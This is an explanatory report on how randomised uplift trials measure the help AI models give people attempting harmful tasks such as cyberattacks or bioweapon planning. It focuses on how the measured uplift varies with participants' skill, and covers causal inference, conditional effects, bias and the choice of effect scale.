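# How AI misuse uplift varies with the skill of the user

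## What an uplift trial measures and what its average leaves out

Misuse uplift is the difference that access to an AI model makes to a person's ability to do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a dangerous pathogen. The baseline is what that person could do with the tools they would otherwise have, mostly search engines, textbooks and videos. Governments and AI developers try to measure uplift to help decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs.

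Testing a model alone cannot measure how much it helps a user. The model may score well on a written virology exam while its user asks the wrong questions, misses a wrong answer or lacks the manual skill to act on a right one. It may also supply only what a web search would have found. Evaluators therefore run uplift trials, in which they give some participants a model (the treatment arm) and others only conventional tools (the control arm), set everyone the same task and compare the results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 76 novices the internet alone and 77 the internet plus AI models.

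Such trials are fairly new and mostly small. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run them, covering 16 studies. Seven of the studies were at least partly about worst-case misuse, and the median sample was 110 people. The trials measure misuse only indirectly. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals and set them tasks that stand in for the harmful ones.

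The choice of control arm affects the result as much as the choice of model does. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured gain from an assistant is relative to a particular earlier tool. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that control participants usually have internet access, and that search engines now build AI into their results. A control arm that gets some AI help will tend to make the model look less useful than it is. The choice of task also affects the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) mentions volunteers who mostly completed a protocol without AI, which leaves a model little room to help, and recommends adding constraints such as a time limit.

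### The word "uplift"

Organisations define "uplift" differently. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, in its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, tied human uplift evaluations to bad actors and harmful tasks. In its work on AI as a scientific assistant, however, it used "human uplift study" for any measurement of how much AI improves a user's performance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used the term for changes in performance between one version of a model and the next, with no human in the comparison.

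The word "uplift" also implies improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI access does not improve performance, and the *Principles and Guidelines* avoid "uplift" as a main label for the same reason. The term is too well established to drop, so this report uses it to mean the causal effect of access to an AI model on how well a person performs a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. That effect may be positive, zero or negative. For example, a confident wrong answer produces negative uplift if it leads a competent person to pursue an approach that doesn't work.

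The definition refers to access, not use, so a participant who has the model but ignores it still belongs to the treatment arm, and their result counts towards the effect.

### Two outcomes for every person

Each participant has two potential outcomes for the same task at the same time. Y(1) is the result she would get with the model, and Y(0) is the result she would get without it. Her individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). On a pass-or-fail task, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, this effect is +1 if she would pass only with the model, −1 if she would pass only without it, and 0 if her result would be the same either way.

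A user does the task either with the model or without it, so nobody can observe the difference between the results she would get each way. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

Testing her twice, first without the model and then with it, would show the model's effect on her only if two conditions described by Holland hold. Her result without the model must not depend on when she makes the attempt, and the first attempt must leave her unchanged for the second. A light switch meets both conditions well enough, which is why flicking it once or twice convinces anyone that it works the lamp. A person learning a skill doesn't meet them, because someone who has struggled through a task on Monday is better at it on Tuesday, with or without a model.

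Holland's other way out is to give up on the individual and ask about the group. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects over a stated population:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the mean over that population. The second equality holds because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The method depends on this because the two means can come from different people.

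In an invented example, four people attempt a task marked out of ten and, unlike in a real trial, we can see both potential outcomes for each person.

| Person (illustration) | With the model, Y(1) | Without it, Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| S | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | +2 |

A researcher who can see only one result per person gives the model to two of the four, chosen at random. There are six possible pairs. If P and Q get the model, they average 4.5 against 5.5 for R and S, and the model appears to lower scores by a point. If R and S get it, the model appears to raise scores by 5 points. The other four pairs give apparent gains of 3.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Any one of these results may be far from the true average effect, but the mean of all six, counting the first as −1, is 2, which equals the true average effect,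 so random assignment does not systematically overstate or understate it.

Suppose instead that people choose for themselves whether to use the model, and that R and S are the ones who like new software. They will choose the model every time, so the gap will always be 5. Repeating the study will only make the researcher more confident in a figure that is more than twice the true value.

That is the case for random assignment. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, define a randomised experiment by two features: the researcher controls who gets the treatment, and the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the participants, seen or unseen. Skill, motivation and patience then have no systematic connection with the arm a person lands in. The same goes for the potential outcomes themselves. The people with the model are, apart from the luck of the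 draw, a fair sample of everyone's Y(1), and the people without it are a fair sample of everyone's Y(0). In symbols,

E[Y | model] − E[Y | no model] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = ATE

Without random assignment, the left-hand side also includes selection bias, which is the difference between how often the two groups would have succeeded unaided. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model adds exactly 10 points to everybody's chance of success, and that unaided, the people who choose to use it would have succeeded 30% of the time and the people who do not would have succeeded 10% of the time. Users then succeed 40% of the time and non-users 10%, and 20 points of that 30-point gap come from selection bias. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that this bias can be arbitrarily large when outcomes have no upper bound. It is an especially clear risk when measuring uplift,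 because skilled people may well differ from unskilled people in how readily they take up a new tool.

The estimate still depends on luck. With four participants it ranged from −1 to 5, and only larger samples narrow that range. Athey and Imbens add that some uncertainty would remain even if the participants were the entire population of interest, because half of the potential outcomes would still be missing.

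### What the average cannot recover

Random assignment lets a trial estimate the average outcome with and without the model, and therefore the difference between them, but not how many people the model helps. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. Among 1,000 people, 100 might succeed either way, 100 only with the model, and 800 in neither case. Or 50 could succeed either way, 150 only with the model, and 50 only without it because the model misleads them, while the other 750 fail either way. A trial would produce the same success rates in both cases.

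*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) describes a doctor who was planning a drug trial for high-risk coronavirus patients. He assumed that the drug would raise survival by 25 percentage points, which he considered conservative. Since each patient either lives or dies, the simplest reading of a rise from 30% to 55% is that, of 1,000 patients, 300 would live with or without the drug, 450 would die either way, and the drug would save 250. The paper describes this as a 100% benefit for 25% of the patients. The average effect then depends on how many of the patients in the trial are ones the drug would save.

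Some of this variation between people is unpredictable, but some is related to characteristics that a researcher can record before the trial starts. Skill in the task is an obvious candidate.

### Two trials with the same average

In a hypothetical trial A, the model helps everyone equally, raising each user's chance of success from 10% to 20%. In a hypothetical trial B, 80% of the users are novices, who succeed 5% of the time with or without the model. The other 20% have training, and the model raises their chance of success from 30% to 80%. With 500 people in each arm, both trials have 50 expected successes without the model and 100 with it.

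| Illustration | People per arm | Successes without the model | Successes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, all users | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Trial B, novices | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Trial B, trained users | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Trial B, all users | 500 | 50 | 100 |

Both trials report a rise from 10% to 20%, and a reader who sees only the averages cannot tell them apart.

The two trials point to different dangers. In trial A, the model doubles the on-paper odds of success for anyone who tries, so the worry is how many people might try, and a developer would want safeguards that hold against the general public. In trial B, an untrained attacker is no more dangerous than before, but someone with a relevant degree goes from failing more than half the time to succeeding four times in five. A safeguard that stops only beginners' clumsy requests would then block people the model wasn't helping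 and might not stop trained users.

Trial B's average also depends on whom the organisers recruited. With the same model and task, they would have found no uplift if they had enrolled only novices, a rise from 17.5% to 42.5% (25 points) with an even split of novices and trained users, and a rise of 50 points with trained users alone. In trial A, the average would be 10 points with any mix of participants. According to Athey and Imbens, most concerns about applying results from one setting to another arise because effects vary between people and the people differ between settings.

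The average effect can be zero even when the model has strong effects in both directions. A model that helps beginners and hinders specialists could look harmless on average, and so could one that does the reverse. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* (2025) describes the extreme case in medicine, where two groups of equal size respond in opposite ways. The average effect then tends towards zero, and a larger or better trial will not change that. In less extreme cases, Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004) argue in *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages*, trial averages can conceal substantial benefit for some patients, little for many and harm for a few.

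The average is what a randomised trial estimates most directly, and it is still the right quantity for some decisions. Holland gives the example of a state education director choosing one reading programme for every first-grader in the state, who needs to know the average effect over all those children. A company deciding whether to release a model seems to be in a similar position, since its one choice covers all users. But the average relevant to misuse is over the people who would attempt harm, while the trial's average is over the people who answered a recruitment notice. These averages are the same if uplift is the same for everyone, but if uplift varies with skill, they match only when the two groups happen to have the same mix of skill, and nobody has ensured that they do. Paskov and colleagues also observe that policy decisions in this area often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour,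 where an average over ordinary participants is least informative.

It would help to know the average effect among people of a given skill, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect. Those who commission trials have begun to ask for this evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), and the stated reason was a gap in understanding how the risks from AI-enabled hacking are spread across attackers, particularly those below expert level. The same question of whose success the model raises, and by how much, applies to biology, chemistry and any other field in which a model might assist harm.

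## Uplift as a function of the user

Let X stand for something researchers know about a person before the trial begins, such as her score on a biology test. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average effect of model access among people with the same value of X:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The vertical bar means "among people with". If the test has 20 marks, τ(5) is the average uplift among people who scored 5, and τ(15) is the average among people who scored 15. X can also be a list, such as test score and years of laboratory work, and τ then has one value for each combination. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of how AI could assist biological attacks, recommends that evaluators do roughly this by reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. It suggests that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less relative to what they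 can already do, but that even a modest gain by these groups could matter more.

### Individuals, subgroups and the whole sample

τ(5) is not the effect on any particular person who scored 5. On a pass-or-fail task, for example, a CATE of 0.1 is nobody's effect. It is still the best guess for a person about whom researchers know only X. As Zhang, Li and Liu (2020), in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, note, no other guess has a smaller mean squared error.

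Testing the same person first without a model and then with one does not necessarily isolate the model's effect on that person. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plans with a model on the second. No group revised its plans without a model, so the study cannot show how much of the change in a participant's grade came from the model and how much from a second day's work.

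A subgroup average pools several values of X under one label. In the hypothetical trial B, the success rate of "trained users" rose from 30% to 80%. Suppose half of them had taken one course and went from 25% to 65%, while the other half had a degree and went from 35% to 95%. The subgroup's 50-point uplift is then the average of two CATEs, 40 and 60 points, and it would rise if the organisers recruited a larger share of graduates.

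The overall average pools everyone:

ATE = Σ τ(x) · P(X = x)

P(X = x) is the share of the sample with that value of X, and the sum runs over all values of X. For trial B, where X is either novice or trained, the sum is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. Recruiting a different mix of users changes the weights P(X = x) but not τ(x).

A study's eligibility rules exclude some users, so its results don't measure uplift for them. Gupta and colleagues wanted participants with little training, but their rules differed by domain. Biology participants needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have completed a major in the field. Nuclear participants needed no background and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The study confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain. Differences between the participants could explain part of that contrast,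 since "non-expert" meant something different in each domain.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate τ(x) as well as the overall average. A coin toss that ignores everything about the participants also ignores everything about the participants who scored 5. Among them, those with the model and those without it differ only by luck, so

E[Y | model, X = x] − E[Y | no model, X = x] = τ(x)

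In effect, the trial contains a smaller trial at each skill level. Zhang and colleagues list three assumptions behind this equation. Within each level of X, assignment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, which randomisation guarantees. People at that level must have some chance of being assigned to either arm. Finally, one person's assignment must not affect another's result. This assumption can fail even in a randomised trial, for example if a participant with the model passes its answers to someone in the control arm.

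When a trial has few people at a given level of expertise, chance can put nearly all of them in one arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring expertise first in trials with fewer than 500 people, then randomising in blocks within each level.

### What may go into X

X can include any characteristic that assignment to the model could not have changed, such as age, past use of AI tools, or skill measured before assignment. It cannot include how much a participant used the model during the trial, because only participants given access could use it.

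Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has no effect on anyone. Half the participants in each arm are keen and succeed 30% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time, so each arm has a 20% success rate. In the treatment arm, the keen participants use the model heavily. An analyst who compares these heavy users with the whole control arm finds 30% against 20% and reports 10 points of uplift. If the less keen participants had been the heavy users, the same comparison would have suggested that the model lowered success.

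*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains that selecting people on something the treatment affects makes the experimental groups differ in other characteristics, including ones nobody measured. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction, and a larger sample does not remove it. The mistake is common even among specialists. Of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected.

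Testing skill at the end of the trial causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If the model teaches people some biology, the low scorers in the two arms are no longer comparable, because those in the treatment arm stayed weak despite the model's help, while those in the control arm include people who would have learned from it.

The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend testing domain competence before randomisation, and describe AI literacy and domain expertise as the strongest expected moderators of AI's effects. They also list "AI usage patterns" among the subgroups worth analysing, which is sound advice only if the phrase refers to habits from before the trial.

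Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that measuring a characteristic before treatment may change how people react to the treatment. A biology test just before a biology task, for example, could show participants what to look up. Both arms would get the same hint, so the comparison would remain fair, but it would estimate uplift only for people who had received the hint. Testing participants some weeks earlier, or using records of their past courses instead, should reduce the problem.

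It is still reasonable to ask how much the model helps the people who actually use it. Researchers can answer this with principal stratification, which classifies people by what they would do under each assignment. If the control arm has no access to the model, there are two types of people, those who would use the model if they had access and those who would not. Assignment cannot change a person's type, so type could validly be included in X, but researchers can observe it only in the treatment arm.

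Researchers can still estimate the average effect among people who would use the model if given access, known as the complier average causal effect. If access does nothing for people who never open the model, the whole average effect comes from those who do. For example, if access raises the success rate by 6 percentage points and 60% of the treatment arm use the model, the average effect among users is 6 / 0.6 = 10 percentage points.

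Dividing the effect of access by the share of people who use the model, at each skill level, can help explain a difference in uplift. Suppose access adds 6 points among novices, of whom 40% use the model, and 12 points among trained people, of whom 80% use it. The effect per user is 15 points in both groups, so trained people gain more from access only because more of them use the model.

The *Principles and Guidelines* make the effect of assignment the primary result and the complier effect a check on it, which suits a definition of uplift based on access. But they suggest, as an example, counting someone as compliant if she used the tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under that cut-off, a person who used the model for half the tasks would count as a non-user, although it may have helped her. The share of users would then be too small, and dividing the effect of assignment by it would overstate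 the benefit. For the calculation to be correct, anyone who used the model at all has to count as a user.

### Whether skill causes the difference

Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 25 points among people with training and 5 points among people without it. Skill is then an effect modifier, but the trial has not shown that training causes the larger gain, because the researchers randomly assigned who used the model but not who had training. Trained people may also be more motivated, have more time or have greater general ability, and any of these could make a model more useful to them.

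VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates two claims that researchers often run together. Effect modification concerns one intervention, whose effect differs between groups of people as they are. Interaction concerns two interventions. Let Y(m, s) be the result a person would get if researchers set both her model access, m, and her training, s, where 1 means she has it and 0 means she does not. The two claims, stated as differences in success rates, are:

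Effect modification: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | trained] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | untrained]

Interaction: E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] ≠ E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The first line compares two groups of people, and the second compares the same people with and without training, although each person has only one training history.

VanderWeele describes a drug for high blood pressure that works better in people with a certain genotype, which also affects hair colour. The drug's effect therefore differs by hair colour, which makes hair colour an effect modifier. Dyeing a patient's hair would not affect her blood pressure, so hair colour and the drug do not interact. A certificate in microbiology could be like hair colour if it mostly identifies people who persist with difficult problems.

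Confounding can also hide a real interaction. In another of VanderWeele's examples, a weight-loss drug for children works better when combined with exercise. Sugary diets make children both more active and heavier, and these influences could cancel out, making the drug appear to work equally well in active and inactive children. VanderWeele thinks exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation could hide most of an interaction. In an uplift trial, training might increase what people get from a model, but the trained participants might also be busy professionals who give the task less attention. In that case, a flat relationship between skill and uplift would not show that training is irrelevant.

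Whether effect modification or interaction matters depends on the decision. Effect modification is enough to predict which users would gain most, and adjusting for motivation could be a mistake there, because the prediction is about trained attackers as they are, including their motivation. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review covering 107 studies of effect modification, makes the same point about four studies that discussed residual confounding of the modifier. It considers that discussion unnecessary because such confounding is part of what effect modification describes. But someone asking whether a novice could get more from a model by taking a course first needs to know about interaction.

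A trial that also randomised training could answer that question. Researchers would recruit untrained people, give half of them a course, and then give the model to half of those who took the course and half of those who didn't. Motivation, time and ability would differ only by chance across the four groups. If uplift were 5 points without the course and 8 points with it, the course would account for only 3 of the 20 points that separated trained from untrained people in the first trial. The rest would come from the kind of people who get trained, or from something a course does not supply. But a few weeks of teaching can't replace a doctorate, and researchers would hesitate to teach strangers a dangerous skill, even through a harmless substitute task.

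### How many people the model helps

Like the overall average, a CATE does not reveal how many people the model helps, but it does limit the possibilities. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, sort people into four types by their two potential outcomes, which here are whether they would succeed with the model and whether they would succeed without it. Suppose 5% of a group with the same skill would succeed without the model and 15% would succeed with it. Between 0% and 5% of the group would then succeed either way, so between 10% and 15% would succeed only with the model.

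- The 5% who succeed without the model are the share t plus the people whom the model would hurt, so the share hurt is 5% − t.
- The 15% who succeed with it are the share t plus the people whom the model helps, so the share helped is 15% − t.
- Everyone else, 80% + t, fails either way.

No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 5%. The two extremes are:

| Type of user (illustration) | If t = 5% | If t = 0 |
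|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 5% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with the model (helped) | 10% | 15% |
| Succeeds only without it (hurt) | 0% | 5% |
| Fails either way | 85% | 80% |

The share of users who succeed only because of the model can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 15%. More participants would make the estimates of the two success rates more precise but would not narrow this range. In general, if the success rate rises from p₀ without the model to p₁ with it, this share is at least p₁ − p₀ and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀.

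The range is much wider when success is neither rare nor nearly certain. If the success rate rises from 40% to 60% with the model, the model could be helping anywhere from 20% to 60% of users and hurting anywhere from none to 40%. Zhang and Richardson show that when both rates lie between 5% and 95%, a 95% prediction interval for the model's effect on any one user is guaranteed to be valid only if it runs from −1 (the model makes the user fail) to +1 (the model makes the user succeed), however large the trial.

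Assuming that the model never makes any user do worse would fix the share helped at 10%, but this assumption is doubtful because AI models can mislead their users. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) stresses that identifying the probability of benefit requires strong assumptions that nobody can test, even in a randomised trial.

A measure of skill can help show how many people the model helps and how many it hurts. Suppose a sample's success rate rises from 5% without the model to 15% with it, and splitting the sample in half by skill shows that novices go from 0% to 30% while trained people go from 10% to 0%. The model must then help exactly 15% of the sample and hurt exactly 5%. Suppose instead that the overall rates are the same, but the 5% who succeed without the model are all experts who always succeed with or without it, and everyone else always fails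 without it. Then the model helps exactly 10% of the sample and hurts nobody.

This split doesn't affect the predicted number of successful attackers, because the model adds 10 successes per 100 people in either column of the table. It does affect how many people the model can be said to have helped, and it can affect forecasts. If a later model stopped misleading the 5% in the right-hand column, and nothing else changed, uplift would rise from 10 points to 15. The same improvement would not change uplift in the left-hand column, where the model misleads nobody.

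### Uplift modelling in marketing

Marketers have names for the same four types. "Persuadables" buy only if they receive an offer, "sure things" buy anyway, "lost causes" never buy, and "sleeping dogs" buy only if left alone. Uplift modelling, which estimates how the effect of an offer varies between customers, predates AI uplift trials by decades. Radcliffe and Surry (2011), in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, trace their interest in it to about 1996.

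They were criticising a tool called the "response model", which estimates how likely a customer with characteristics x is to buy after receiving an offer. It uses no control group, so a high score may only identify someone who was going to buy regardless. An uplift model subtracts the probability of buying without the offer:

P(buys | x, offer) − P(buys | x, no offer)

At US Bank, a response model picked the most promising 30% of customers for a mailing, but mailing them produced almost no extra sales. An uplift model picked a different 30%, and mailing them produced 90% of the extra sales that the bank would have got by mailing everyone.

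A study of misuse can have the same flaw as a response model. If evaluators give an AI model to people of varying skill and record who succeeds, experts will probably do best, but many of them would have succeeded without it. Ranking users by their success with the model therefore identifies capable users without showing whose capability the model increased.

"Uplift" refers to the same quantity in marketing and AI safety, though it is used for different purposes. The glossary in the *Principles and Guidelines* calls the two senses unrelated. Zhang and colleagues prove that the target of uplift modelling equals the CATE under the three assumptions given earlier. Most of the marketing literature does not state these assumptions.

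Marketers' definition of uplift is easier to apply to AI misuse than their methods are. A company can mail an offer to a very large number of customers and observe who buys, while misuse uplift trials are small and measure a substitute task. A marketer can also check a prediction by mailing the chosen customers and counting sales. Evaluators can't run that kind of check on attackers, so trustworthy uncertainty estimates matter more. Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026) observe in *Significance-First Splitting* that Radcliffe and Surry's method directly finds groups with different uplift by repeatedly splitting customers, but lacks valid statistical inference.

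### Users who cannot succeed alone

Some people would have no chance of completing a task without a model. For them Y(0) is always 0, so τ(x) is their success rate with the model. If 15% of them succeed with it, it has helped exactly 15%, because it cannot hurt people who would have failed anyway. In a skilled group whose success rate rises from 70% to 85%, the CATE is also 15 points, but the share helped could be anywhere from 15% to 30%, because the model may have caused some people to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Unlike a ratio of the two success rates, the CATE is defined even when the baseline is zero.

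Establishing that the baseline is zero is harder. If none of 40 people in a control arm succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 7%, since 40 failures in a row would then happen about one time in 20. With a 15% success rate in the treatment arm, the share of people the model helped could be as low as 8%. A zero also depends on the conditions of the trial. Someone who cannot complete a task in an afternoon with a search engine might manage it in six months, in which case the model saved her time but did not make the task possible.

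If people with no skill fail even with the model, their CATE on a pass-or-fail task is zero, even if the model helped them get most of the way. A graded outcome can capture that progress. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each part of a plan on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. But a model that improves a plan from very poor to mediocre may not make it any more likely to work.

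That study also excluded most of the people for whom a baseline of zero is most likely, because it required participants in every domain except nuclear to have passed a relevant college course. Estimating τ for people with no training in the other three domains would require another trial or extrapolating from people who have some training.

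## How model access and skill combine

A trial that recruits both novices and trained people, and gives half of each group a model, produces four success rates. Suppose, as an illustration, that novices succeed 1% of the time without the model and 5% with it, while trained people succeed 40% of the time without it and 60% with it. Researchers often summarise results like these with a regression equation:

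Y = a + b(access) + c(skill) + d(access × skill)

Y is the success rate. Access is 1 with the model and 0 without it, and skill is 1 for trained people and 0 for novices, so the product is 1 only for trained people who have the model. Putting in each of the four combinations shows what the coefficients mean:

- a = 1%, the novices' success rate without the model
- b = 4 points, the uplift among novices (5 − 1)
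- c = 39 points, the trained people's lead over novices when neither has the model (40 − 1)
- d = 16 points, the uplift among trained people minus the uplift among novices (20 − 4)

In an equation with a product term, b is the effect of the model where skill is 0, not its average effect. If half the participants are trained, the average effect here is 12 points, three times b.

Skill can also be measured as a test score, s, in which case the uplift is b + d × s. If b is 10 points and d is −0.5 points per mark on a 20-mark test, uplift is 10 points for someone who scored zero, 5 points for someone who scored 10, and zero for someone with full marks. In this equation, uplift can only change with score in a straight line. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, repeat a warning from earlier work that estimates can mislead at skill levels with few participants, and that the true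 pattern may not be a straight line. For example, if a model helped students but not beginners or specialists, d could be near zero.

### Substitutes and complements

The model substitutes for skill if d is negative, meaning it adds less for people with more skill, and complements skill if d is positive, meaning it adds more for them. The coefficient also measures how much the model widens the gap between the groups, or narrows it if d is negative. In the illustration, trained people lead novices by 39 points without the model and by 55 points with it, so the gap widens by 16 points.

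Model access should substitute for skill when the model supplies facts a trained person already knows, and complement skill when the model's answers contain errors that only a trained person would notice. Which effect dominates probably depends on the task, and finding out takes a far larger sample than estimating the average effect. Even with a large enough sample, d would show how uplift differs between people with different levels of skill, not how training would change a given person's uplift.

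"Complementarity" has another meaning in research on human-AI teams. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) quotes the usual definition, that a team is complementary if it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. A model can give a user large uplift even when the team is not complementary in this sense. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems. Novices with AI models did much better than novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better still. This comparison does not determine the sign of d. Estimating d would also require results from experts with access to the models, but the study's experts worked without them.

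### The answer depends on the scale

In the illustration, d is positive because the calculation uses differences between success rates. Ratios give the opposite answer.

| Illustration | Without the model | With the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 5.2 |
| Trained people | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The model raises trained people's success rate by five times as many percentage points as novices', so by that measure it complements skill. But it multiplies novices' success rate by 5 and trained people's by only 1.5, so in relative terms it substitutes for skill. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% success rate means odds of 1.5. The odds ratios also point to substitution.

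The risk ratio depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to a medical article from 1958. The model cuts novices' failure rate from 99% to 95%, a fall of about 4%, and trained people's from 60% to 40%, a fall of a third. Trained people therefore gain more when measured by the ratio of failure rates. Odds ratios avoid this problem because swapping success and failure only inverts them.

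Such reversals happen in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses a lung cancer study in which asbestos raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. The risk ratio is higher for non-smokers (about 6, compared with 4.7 for smokers), but the extra risk is more than six times as large for smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

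VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Since skill and model access will both usually affect success, saying that uplift varies with skill means little unless the researcher names the scale. The exception is a crossover, where the model helps one group and harms the other. If novices' success rate rises from 10% to 20% and experts' falls from 80% to 70%, novices gain and experts lose by every measure.

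Readers cannot work out the differences from the two risk ratios alone. Ratios of 5 and 1.5 fit the illustration above, but they also fit novices who go from 10% to 50% and trained people who go from 20% to 30%. The novices then gain 40 points and the trained people 10, so d is negative. VanderWeele and Knol therefore recommend comparing all four groups with a single reference group or, better, publishing the four rates.

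### Logistic models and hidden differences

A logistic regression has the same right-hand side, but the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b(access) + c(skill) + d(access × skill)

In a logistic model, d compares odds ratios. In the first illustration, it is the natural logarithm of 2.25/5.2, or about −0.84, although d in the linear equation was +16 points. According to VanderWeele and Knol, testing the product term in a logistic model is the most common way to assess interaction in epidemiology. Logistic models never predict a probability below 0 or above 1, and standard software reports the product term's coefficient automatically. Of the 75 epidemiological studies in a review that VanderWeele and Knol cite, most assessed interaction or effect modification, but only one reported it on the difference scale.

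If d is zero in a logistic model, the odds ratio is the same at every skill level. The risk difference is not. Suppose the model triples everyone's odds of success:

| Success rate without the model (illustration) | With the model | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

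Tripling the odds adds the same amount, about 1.1, to everyone's log-odds. The curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same step adds many percentage points near 50% and very few near 0% or 100%. A paper could therefore truthfully report no interaction between skill and model access in its logistic model even when one group's uplift in percentage points is 13 times another's. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states more generally that a zero product term on the odds ratio scale does not imply zero interaction in the probabilities.

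Statisticians disagree about how seriously to take differences that come only from the shape of the curve. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on modelling social networks, calls them "mechanical" interactions. Rohrer and Arslan report that some psychologists find them less interesting for that reason. However, an editorial in a leading sociology journal told researchers not to use the logistic coefficient at all to judge interaction.

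Rohrer and Arslan argue that the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. They simulate a company that offers mentoring to discourage staff from quitting during a pandemic. Mentoring cuts the quitting rate from 46% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. If the company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible, it should mentor on-site staff. But the logistic model shows a larger effect on remote staff's underlying inclination to quit. If on-site staff were quitting only because of the pandemic, the company might do better to mentor remote staff after the pandemic.

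A forecast of successful attacks depends on the change in the probability of success. If 100 people with a 50% chance of success get the model in the table, about 25 more of them will succeed, and the harm is the same whether or not the interaction between skill and model access is mechanical. The logistic coefficient is more useful for forecasts about people whose unaided success rate differs from that of the trial's participants, for example because they have months rather than an afternoon. Applying the trial's odds ratio to them is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes the ratio is the same for them.

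### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the main measure of misuse uplift:

U = performance of the human with AI / performance of the human alone

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means it multiplies performance by five. They argue that the ratio is easy for non-specialists to understand and that, because it has no units, it allows comparisons between tasks measured in different units. They suggest that regulators could require a review whenever the ratio passes a set value. In their table of published studies, the ratios range from 0.94, for teams planning biological attacks, to 2.5, for people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons.

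U has no units, but because it is a ratio, it is meaningful only when the score has a true zero. Suppose graders mark plans from 0 to 10 and the model raises the average from 2 to 4, so U is 2. If they had numbered the same scale from 1 to 11, the average would have risen from 3 to 5 and U would have been 1.67. This is a problem for many subjective quality scores, which lack a true zero, but not for success rates.

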